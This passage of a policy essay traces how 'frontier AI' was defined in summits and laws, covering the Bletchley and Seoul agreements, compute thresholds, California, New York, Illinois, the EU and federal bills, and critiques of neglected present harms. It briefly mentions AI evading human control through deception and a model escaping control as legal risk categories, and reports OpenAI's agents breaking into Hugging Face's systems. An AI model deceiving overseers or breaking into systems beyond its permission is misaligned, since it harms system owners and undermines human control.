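None of the ambiguities had legal consequences, because the Declaration imposes no duties. The countries resolved to cooperate on identifying and understanding the risks, to act on them "as appropriate", and to support an international research network. Each would develop its own policies, which might differ according to national circumstances and laws. They only encouraged companies to be open about how they measure and limit harmful capabilities. The countries did not agree on a threshold, a licence, a common test or an enforcement body, and the only date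 they set was for another meeting in 2024.

Two further agreements at the summit are easy to confuse with the Declaration. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes all three:

| Agreement | Who agreed | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | 28 countries and the EU | A shared description of frontier AI and its risks, and cooperation on research and policy |
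| "State of the Science" report, 2 November | All the countries attending | Support for an independent scientific report under Yoshua Bengio |
| Statement on safety testing, 2 November | Some of the countries, and the companies developing frontier AI | Countries would develop public testing "depending on their circumstances", and companies would support independent testing of their next models |

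The testing statement came closest to a practical obligation, but only some of the countries that agreed to the Declaration joined it. Participants also discussed stronger measures, such as requiring developers to prove a model safe before releasing it, perhaps only above a certain level of capability, and having governments test models early in training. They put these off to later summits. Such rules would have required a much more exact definition of frontier AI than the Declaration's.

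### Seoul

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They kept the "match or exceed" definition but extended it from models to "models or systems". This matters because a system may include the scaffolds and tools that can make an ordinary model perform like a better one. The companies did not adopt the Declaration's clause on harmful narrow AI, so a company whose only dangerous product was an AI tool that searches for toxins would have made no commitment about it.

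The central promise, taken from the British menu, was that each company would publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France. The framework would set out the thresholds at which severe risks from the company's models would be intolerable unless reduced. If the company could not keep the risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or release the model. This went well beyond the White House pledges, in which the companies had not explained how test results would affect a release.

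The sixteen signatories included Samsung, the Korean internet company Naver, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the French developer Mistral, as well as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Few of them could claim to match the best model in the world in May 2024. Since the commitments apply only to frontier AI, a company behind the leaders had made promises about a model it might never build. Signing therefore required little of such a company at the time, but it would already be bound, at least morally, if it caught up.

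Few companies had detailed policies at first. METR, a testing organisation that, as ARC Evals, had been one of the Frontier AI Taskforce's first partners, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An early edition, published after the Seoul summit, found detailed public commitments of this kind from three developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a less comprehensive policy from Magic, a company that makes coding models.

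### The turn to "general-purpose AI"

By the time of the Seoul summit, the British government had begun to replace the word "frontier" in its plans. On 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit, it turned the Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) described the new body to a parliamentary committee as focused on "advanced AI safety".

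The clearest change came in February 2024, in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government's response to a consultation. In the glossary, the government describes "frontier AI" as a term it had defined for the summit, and says its new proposals concern developers of "highly capable general-purpose AI". It defines the new term in almost the same way, keeping the "match or exceed" test.

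A separate category, "highly capable narrow AI", covers foundation models that do a narrow set of tasks, usually in one field such as biology, and again "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. This nearly settles the ambiguity in the Declaration, because narrow systems must now meet that standard too. Possible harm is no longer part of their definition. The category would include a leading genome language model, but not an ordinary drug-discovery program redirected towards poisons, unless it was also among the best.

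The UK government thought existing regulators could probably deal with narrow systems, since a medical model, for example, already falls under a medical regulator. General-purpose models do not fit within any one regulator's remit. Officials illustrated the problem with a fictional accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, which buys a recruitment tool from another company. The tool rejects a qualified applicant because a foreign developer trained the underlying foundation model on biased employment data. Under equality law, the applicant can usually pursue only the accountancy firm, but it is badly placed to find or fix the fault.

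This case for regulation differs from the one made at Bletchley. The harm is discrimination, which the government had assigned to other forums four months earlier, and the argument concerns who is legally responsible rather than whether a model is unusually dangerous. The argument also weakens the reason for regulating only the best models, because a biased model a year behind the leaders would harm the applicant just as much.

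The government still wanted to limit any new duties to a small number of developers. It proposed "dynamic thresholds" that could change as the technology advanced. At first, these would rely on forecasts of a model's capabilities, based on its training compute and on tests in risky areas. A developer cannot know whether a model matches the best until the model is trained, so applying such a definition before training requires a forecast. Officials thought the two measures together predicted capabilities "reasonably well", at least for the time being.

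They would consider a law only if voluntary measures and existing powers proved inadequate and they were confident that it would significantly reduce risk without unduly holding back innovation and competition. They still expected every country to need legislation eventually.

Bengio's scientific report made a similar change. The government had described it at Bletchley as a report on frontier AI, but the interim version of May 2024 and the full International AI Safety Report of January 2025 both covered general-purpose AI, whether or not a model was among the most advanced. The broader term let Bengio and his colleagues examine older and openly available models, along with bias, privacy and effects on jobs, which the summit had left to others.

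### British policy since 2024

A Labour government took office in July 2024 and promised in that month's King's Speech to seek legislation on developers of "the most powerful" AI models. The phrase still defines models by comparison with others, but in simpler words, without "match", "exceed" or "frontier". In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This moved the institute's remit back towards the serious misuse that had given the Frontier AI Taskforce its name.

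The promised legislation has not followed, and the government's September 2026 update on its AI policy did not list a bill on frontier AI. Britain did more than any other country to spread the term, but no British law applies to frontier AI as a category, so no British court or regulator has had to decide how close a model must be to the best to count as matching it.

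## Frontier AI as an amount of training compute

A developer can work out how much computation a model's training will take before the model exists, but can compare the model with the best in the world only afterwards. The best-known compute threshold began as an example in an appendix to a July 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, who were considering how a regulator might turn their danger-based definition into a usable legal test. One option was to treat any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, "for example" 10²⁶ FLOP, as potentially dangerous. They offered this without "a definite recommendation". Three US states have since written the same number into law as the only criterion that distinguishes a frontier model from other foundation models.

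### The case for a number

Anderljung and colleagues reasoned that models trained with more compute tend to have broader and deeper abilities, so they are probably also more likely to have dangerous ones. A good deal of evidence, including OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, supports the link between compute and broader and deeper abilities. The link to dangerous abilities is an inference, because nobody had measured how the chance of having one rises with compute.

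The threshold has practical advantages over a test of danger. It is simple, and two people with the same records should get the same answer. A developer knows the answer in advance, or nearly so. Because such a training run is expensive, a company that can afford it can probably also afford to test the result. Toner and Fist add that a compute threshold automatically exempts small developers and fits well with rules for data centres, whose owners could help officials find the companies doing the training.

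Anderljung and colleagues suggested two uses for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. As a trigger, which the American states later chose, it brings every foundation model above it under the rules. As an exemption, it excludes models below it, and the rules cover a model above it only if it meets a further test, such as good reason to believe that it could be dangerous. The exemption needs less evidence, because legislators only have to believe that models below the threshold are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, without deciding how many of those above it are harmless. Anderljung and colleagues wanted the exemption to be clear enough that small and academic developers would never have to wonder whether the rules applied to them.

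### What a run of 10²⁶ operations requires

The compute used in a training run is the product of four quantities:

chips × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

Take a developer with 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which companies were buying for AI training in 2023. Each can perform just under 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Chips spend much of a run waiting for data from memory or from one another, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed. After 10 million seconds, or about 116 days, the total is:

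25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 10⁷ = 10²⁶ operations

The run would take about 69 million chip-hours. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $139 million, in line with the white paper's estimate of roughly $100 million. A university with 1,000 of the same chips would need almost eight years to complete it.

An outsider checking the count has to estimate the share of peak speed at which the chips ran. Suppose an inspector knows that a developer used 25,000 chips for 116 days, and the developer claims that they ran at 30% of peak speed. The total would then be 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. The developer can measure the share precisely, but an inspector with only the electricity bills and chip invoices cannot.

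The threshold also does not specify how precise each operation must be, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. An H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast, so a developer that trains in 8 bits can reach 10²⁶ operations in about half the time.

### How the number ages

Better designs, data and training methods keep reducing the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Anderljung and colleagues warned that a fixed threshold would therefore let through increasingly capable models.

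*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere, compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed score at predicting text halved about every eight months, a little less than a threefold reduction each year. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or an annual reduction of between 5.3 and 1.8 times. The study measured only text prediction, so it did not capture gains from later methods such as training models to reason at length.

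The table shows how much compute a developer would need to match a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train when the threshold was set. One set of columns assumes that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, and the other by a factor of six, slightly faster than the top of the study's range. The costs assume the same chips and rental prices as before.

| Years after the threshold was set | Compute needed, threefold saving | Cost | Compute needed, sixfold saving | Cost |
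|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $139 million | 10²⁶ | $139 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $46 million | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | $23 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $15 million | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | $3.9 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $5.1 million | 4.6 × 10²³ | $0.6 million |

If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 needs only 1/27 of that compute by 2026. If it improves sixfold a year, the model needs 1/216. If that level of ability was dangerous in 2023, it is still dangerous in 2026 unless defences have improved, but the model now falls below the threshold.

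The leading companies keep using more training compute. When Anderljung and colleagues published their example threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, no known model had reached it. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a handful have now passed it, and analysts expect about 30 to have done so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By then, the threshold would include many models well behind the leaders.

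The same compute threshold therefore covers too few models for a legislature worried about danger and too many for one that wants to cover only the most advanced models. Raising it would fix the second problem but worsen the first.

### Thresholds that fall, and models just below them

Anderljung and colleagues suggested that the threshold could fall over time as algorithms improve. If algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, the threshold after *n* years would be 10²⁶ ÷ *g*ⁿ. They compared this to dollar amounts in American law that rise with the consumer price index, and proposed setting *g* based on new models' scores on standard benchmarks.

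It is hard to find a value of *g* that everyone accepts. Over three years, the confidence interval in the 2024 study would put the threshold anywhere from 7 × 10²³ to 1.7 × 10²⁵, about a 25-fold range. No agency measures algorithmic efficiency the way statisticians measure prices. Companies would also have a reason to understate their benchmark scores if good scores tightened the rules for everybody.

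A falling threshold would also lose one of the original advantages, that it covered only developers who could pay for extensive safety testing. After three years at the threefold rate, it would apply to developers who had spent about $5 million on compute, and at the sixfold rate to some who had spent less than $1 million. Many of them could not pay for such testing. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their proposals partly assumed that advanced models would keep requiring large resources. If millions of people could make one, they thought, governments might have to concentrate on how people use the models and defending against dangerous uses.

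Still, a formula would work faster than officials can. A US federal agency normally has to publish a proposed definition and consider comments before it becomes binding (Van Arsdale and Frazier, *Defining “Frontier AI”*, 2023). Estimates of how long agencies take to issue a rule range from six months to more than four years, and the Food and Drug Administration puts its own average at 3.5 years. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it would increase about 47-fold in 3.5 years. Congress can authorise quicker updates or let an agency define a term further, as it did when it let the administrator of a pesticide law declare which organisms are pests. But courts may reject an agency's definition on a matter of great economic or political significance if Congress did not clearly authorise it.

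The white paper's other remedy concerns models whose weights are public. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes it, and someone else downloads it and trains it for another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold even though neither party used that much. Anderljung and colleagues proposed minimal requirements for open models trained with one or two orders of magnitude less compute than the threshold, which here means above 10²⁵ or 10²⁴ FLOP. They did not specify the requirements. At the illustrative rent, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $1.4 million, so even light requirements would apply to many small developers.

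### Staying under the line

Toner and Fist expected strict rules to give developers a strong incentive to account for their compute creatively. They compared this to American banking, where institutions must report transactions above $10,000 and some customers split large payments into smaller ones to avoid the reports.

An AI developer could keep a model's reported training compute below a threshold in several ways. It could describe one long training run as two projects. It could use an existing model to write training data for a new one and leave the compute used to write that data out of the count. It could also train a small model to imitate a large one, called distillation, giving the small model abilities that took far more compute to create. These can all be ordinary engineering decisions, which makes evasion hard to prove.

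Toner and Fist concluded that compute would be useful as part of a definition but probably would not work alone for long. Participants in their workshops suggested adding benchmark scores, the financial or energy cost of development, or the extent to which society had come to rely on a model. A regulator could set a high compute threshold and use the extra criteria to include some models below it, or set a low threshold and let developers show that they should be exempt. Toner and Fist's example of the second approach is American copyright law, which exposes many online services to liability but protects those that remove infringing material when notified.

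Sara Hooker, one of the 2023 white paper's 24 authors, made a more basic objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, called the thresholds that governments had adopted shortsighted and likely to fail to reduce risk. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Smaller models often beat larger ones, cleaner data can substitute for more training, and a finished model improves when it gets tools or more time to work on each answer. A count of training operations does not properly reflect any of these factors. She also doubted that anyone could predict which abilities would appear at a given scale, and so saw no scientific basis for choosing any particular threshold.

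Hooker recommended thresholds that change with the field, for instance by covering a top percentage of the models released each year, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. A percentage would stay current longer than a fixed number. But it would always cover some models, even in a year when none was dangerous, and developers could not know whether their models were in the top group until their rivals had released theirs.

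Her argument is most damaging to laws that attach heavy duties to compute alone. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, largely agree on that point. They recommend a threshold as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and would not use it to decide which precautions a developer must take. Wrongly including a model does little harm, because it only means some paperwork for the developer. But the filter does not help with dangerous models below the threshold, or with companies whose unusually efficient methods let them lead the field with less compute.

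### The executive order of October 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, combined a training-compute threshold with a definition based on danger. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", and the word "frontier" appears in neither that definition nor the accompanying reporting rule.

To meet the definition, a model had to be trained on broad data, contain at least tens of billions of parameters (weights), and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform at a high level, or be easy to modify to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. These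 closely resemble three of the white paper's four examples; the order left out the fourth, disinformation. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

Companies developing such models, or planning to, would have to report to the federal government on the models' training, how they protected the weights and the results of safety tests. The order avoided the circularity that troubled Anderljung and colleagues by telling the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting. Until the Secretary did so, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences.

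The drafters set the lower figure to cover specialised models that a single general threshold would miss. Their use of a different number where a smaller model might do comparable harm suggests that they did not think of compute as a measure of danger in itself.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule that kept the interim threshold of 10²⁶, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. State laws have since used the same number. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that Illinois's threshold mirrors the order's, and the same is true of California's and New York's.

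### California joins the word to the number

California's legislators first tried in 2024, with the bill SB 1047. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ more. From 2027, a new Frontier Model Division would have set the compute threshold. The cost condition protected small developers by excluding cheap models. If the rent in the earlier calculation fell from $2 to $1 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $69 million and fall outside the bill.

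Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous or more so.

A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the compute figure but imposed much lighter duties. It came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The definition does not mention danger or how the model compares with others.

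The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A company therefore can't lower the count by splitting one long run into a small original run and a large "update". The count does not expressly include compute used to generate training data or run failed experiments.

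SB 53 places its duties on the "frontier developer", a person who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. Because the definition includes anyone who "intends to use" enough compute, a company can become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run, months before it has a frontier model. The definition also seems to exclude the downloader in the earlier example, because it refers to the compute that "the person has used". The downloader's model has had 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training, but the downloader personally used only 2 × 10²⁵ of that.

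A "large frontier developer" is one whose annual gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The two groups have different duties:

| Duty under SB 53 | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses and restrictions | Yes | |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days | Yes | |
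| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for new models | | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models inside the company | | Yes |

The revenue limit moves SB 1047's protection for small businesses from the model to the company. This is more stable, since cheaper chips do not lower a company's revenue. But revenue is a rough guide to resources. A laboratory with billions from investors and few customers would not be a large frontier developer, while a supermarket chain that trained one big model would be. SB 53 defines an affiliate by control, so investors' revenue counts only if they control the company.

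The law addresses danger through the duties it places on large developers, who have to assess "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model's escape from control. Information that people can already get elsewhere in substantially similar form does not count. A company can tell whether the law applies by counting operations and checking its accounts, and only then has to judge danger. This removes the circularity from the white paper's definition, but a dangerous model below 10²⁶ operations remains outside the law. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller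 companies or from behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

An earlier draft would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the scope of the law, according to a California Legislature analysis. In the final version, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions, and the Legislature decides. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a Georgetown University database, lists the factors that the department has to consider. They include whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The factors are close to the tests that Anderljung and colleagues set for a legal definition.

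SB 53 uses "frontier" in two senses. Under its definition, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP remains a frontier model permanently, even after better models overtake it and it is no longer at the frontier in the ordinary sense. The Department of Technology has to consider whether "frontier model" still applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development".

### New York and Illinois

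New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally defined a "large developer" by its spending on compute. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a company qualified if it had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million on such models altogether. The original act also covered distilled models that cost over $5 million in compute and exempted accredited colleges engaged in academic research, according to a summary on JD Supra.

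Hochul had signed the act on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendment passed in March 2026. It replaced the spending tests with California's $500 million revenue threshold. The amended act uses only the threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its wording follows California's, which has no clause on distillation.

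This change matters for a company that trains a large model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and uses it to train a small one with 10²⁵ FLOP. The small model might have most of the large one's abilities. Training it would cost about $14 million at the illustrative rent, so the original New York act would have covered it. Under the amended text, it is probably not a frontier model. The company is still a frontier developer because of its large model, but it must publish facts about new models only if they are frontier models.

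An office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act, according to Davis Polk. The 10²⁶ figure is in the statute itself, so changing it would ordinarily take another act of the legislature.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the law as the first of its kind to require independent safety audits. SB 315 defines a frontier model and a large frontier developer as California does, but its definition of a frontier developer differs slightly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model, and omits California's reference to the compute that this person has used. Those specifications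 count the original training run, so an Illinois court might find that someone who downloads another developer's model and adds 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training is a frontier developer.

One of the penalty clauses also appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to a "large frontier model", a term the act does not define. Legislators probably meant a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

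| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Frontier model | Foundation model, more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, for large developers |
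| Who may change the number | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Legislature | Legislature, with yearly advice from the emergency management agency from 2029 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one regulatory template. Crowell & Moring point out that the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in effect means every major developer in the world. Because the laws share a definition, those companies don't have to decide separately for each state whether a model is covered. But if the 10²⁶ threshold is wrong, three legislatures would have to correct it.

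Other states have considered the same test. Utah's bill HB 286 used thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, but it died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### Europe's threshold of 10²⁵

The EU's AI Act does not use the word "frontier", and its compute threshold is a tenth of the American one. Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model has "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This is close to the British definition from the Bletchley summit. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put it above the European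 threshold and well below the American one.

The European threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk, so the provider of a model above it can argue that the model, exceptionally, does not present such risks. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can consider the model's benchmark results, the size and quality of its training data, and its number of users. Toner and Fist's workshops had discussed several of these extra criteria. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, so the duty can begin before training ends.

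The Act's counting rules are broader too. A recital in its explanatory introduction includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the American laws do not mention. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest, as a rough guide, that anyone who modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The downloader who added 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ would be below that share.

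The Commission can change the threshold by a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Under the Act, it should do so as algorithms and hardware improve. European officials can therefore correct an outdated number without a new law, whereas California's can only recommend a correction. But developers cannot be sure that a model just below 10²⁵ will stay outside the rules, because the Commission could change the threshold or designate the model anyway.

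### Federal law in late 2026

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December 2026 (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*), but the federal government is using the word "frontier" again. According to Crowell & Moring, a Trump administration executive order set up a voluntary regime for "frontier models" and left the director of the National Security Agency to set the compute figure. Biden's order did not use the word, but it defined the models it covered partly by a compute figure.

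The leading bill would have put the states' compute threshold into federal law. In June, members of the House of Representatives from both parties proposed a framework that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). On 23 July, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. It applies only to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

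The ban on state rules appears to be wider than the bill's own scope. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes it as protecting "artificial intelligence developers", without the compute figure, and raises the possibility that courts could read "developer" broadly. If they did, a state might be unable to lower its own threshold to 10²⁵, while the federal act would impose no such duties on models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

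On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws in force if they were more protective than the federal one. A lower state threshold would probably survive under that version, though someone would have to decide whether a law that covers more models but requires less of each one is "more protective". She had not released the full text by the end of November.

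The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bills it has not passed will lapse. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what form their AI legislation would take. Sponsors of a federal definition will then have to reintroduce it, around the time the New York and Illinois laws come into force and California's Department of Technology delivers its first advice on whether 10²⁶ operations is still the right threshold.

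## Whether the category serves leading companies and neglects present harms

The state laws on frontier models require large developers to assess catastrophic risks, which do not include discrimination. They would do little for a job applicant rejected by a biased recruitment tool, like the one in the British government's accountancy example. Campaigners and academics warned in 2023 that the category would leave gaps like this. Other critics thought it would let a few large companies write rules that kept out their rivals, and some objected to the word "frontier" itself.

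### Harms that had already happened

The British government published the scope of the Bletchley summit in late September 2023, and experts criticised it within hours. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, warned that a narrow focus on frontier AI risked overlooking many other harms. Jack Stilgoe suggested other priorities, including election misinformation, deepfake abuse, workers' rights and privacy. Allan Nixon, a former adviser to the Prime Minister, was also among the critics. When the agenda came out in October, Stilgoe called its risks "mostly imaginary", as Nerlich records on Making Science Public.

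Few supporters of frontier rules denied that AI was already hurting people. The objection that the category neglects present harms therefore also depends on the claims that frontier risks were speculative and that focusing on them would take attention away from people AI was already harming.

The critics had good evidence that AI was already causing harm. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics whom Nerlich quotes, pointed to research showing that systems used in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance were inaccurate and prejudiced. Chatham House's *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023) cites recruitment systems that had recommended fewer women for roles, and notes that the summit programme did not mention gender. Amnesty International UK pointed to the racially unequal effects of AI in social security, where people were still waiting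 for justice after four years.

On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, an open letter. Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, one of the letter's organisers, summarised it in a press release, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). The signatories complained that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". They called it a closed event, too focused on the remote "existential risks" of systems built by the companies that now wanted to shape the rules, according to the text published by UNI Global Union, a union federation that signed. Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* also lists Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry's power, as signatories.

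Whether the risks were speculative depends on which risks the critics meant. Extinction was speculative in 2023 and still is. In a review published in 2026, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of catastrophe. However, the white paper's definition of frontier AI does not require a risk of extinction, and the risk of a cyberattack that disrupted key services worldwide would be enough. Anderljung and colleagues agreed in July 2023 that no deployed model could yet do that kind of damage, so the critics were right that the risk lay in the future. Hacking became a present risk in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical for cyberattacks soon afterwards.

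### Whether frontier rules displaced other rules

The main reply to the critics was that frontier rules would add to other rules. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that regulation of frontier AI "should only be one part of a broader policy portfolio" and that governments should deal urgently with the risks of existing systems. They also thought most of their proposed safety standards, such as risk assessment and outside testing, suited other foundation models.

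This is a fair answer to the charge that they wanted to ignore present harms, but it does not guarantee that anyone would write the other rules. The British government gave a similar answer when it left misinformation and bias to other forums, and cited its own white paper on AI regulation as one place where that work was happening. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law, pointed out to Infosecurity Magazine that the white paper "makes no regulatory changes".

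Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants different headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. This is evidence that the public is not distracted, but it is weaker evidence about governments, because ministers have limited staff and parliamentary time.

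American legislators have addressed both frontier AI and present harms. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. That autumn California passed its frontier law and a law on companion chatbots, and brought in regulations on discrimination by automated hiring systems. An Illinois law against discriminatory uses of AI by employers took effect in January 2026, six months before the governor signed the state's frontier law.

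Action on discrimination stalled in Colorado even though the state had no frontier law to distract from it. In 2024 the state passed a law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Businesses objected to the cost, and in August 2025 legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. Three states are too few to prove much, but the pattern among them is the opposite of what the critics' prediction implies.

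Britain fits the prediction better. In 2025 the government renamed its safety institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias, and it had not introduced a general AI bill to deal with such harms. But it had not introduced a frontier bill either, so the problem seems to have been a reluctance to legislate on AI at all. David Leslie and colleagues make a related complaint in the European University Institute's *Frontier AI Power and the Public Interest*, arguing that the international initiatives of 2023 mostly produced voluntary, light-touch results.

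The federal bills before Congress in late 2026 could strengthen the objection. If courts read the FRONTIER Act's ban on new state duties broadly, a state might be unable to make the company behind a hiring tool pay for a bias audit. A law about catastrophic risk would then directly block a law about an existing harm, even if it drew no attention away from that harm. Trahan's revised version would avoid this if the state law counted as more protective.

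Since 2023 some people on both sides have moved closer together. Three members of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch write in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) that they take long-term risks seriously, but think that extreme positions such as those about superintelligence weaken governance. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar defends looking ahead, but only to futures that people can reasonably understand from present technology and institutions. That limit includes AI helping a novice make a known weapon, but may exclude the arrival of a superintelligence.

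### Who wrote the white paper

*Frontier AI Regulation* has 24 authors, eight of whom list OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research arm, Cohere For AI, among their affiliations. A ninth had worked for OpenAI as a contractor. Company staff made up a larger share of the six lead authors, two of whom worked at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind.

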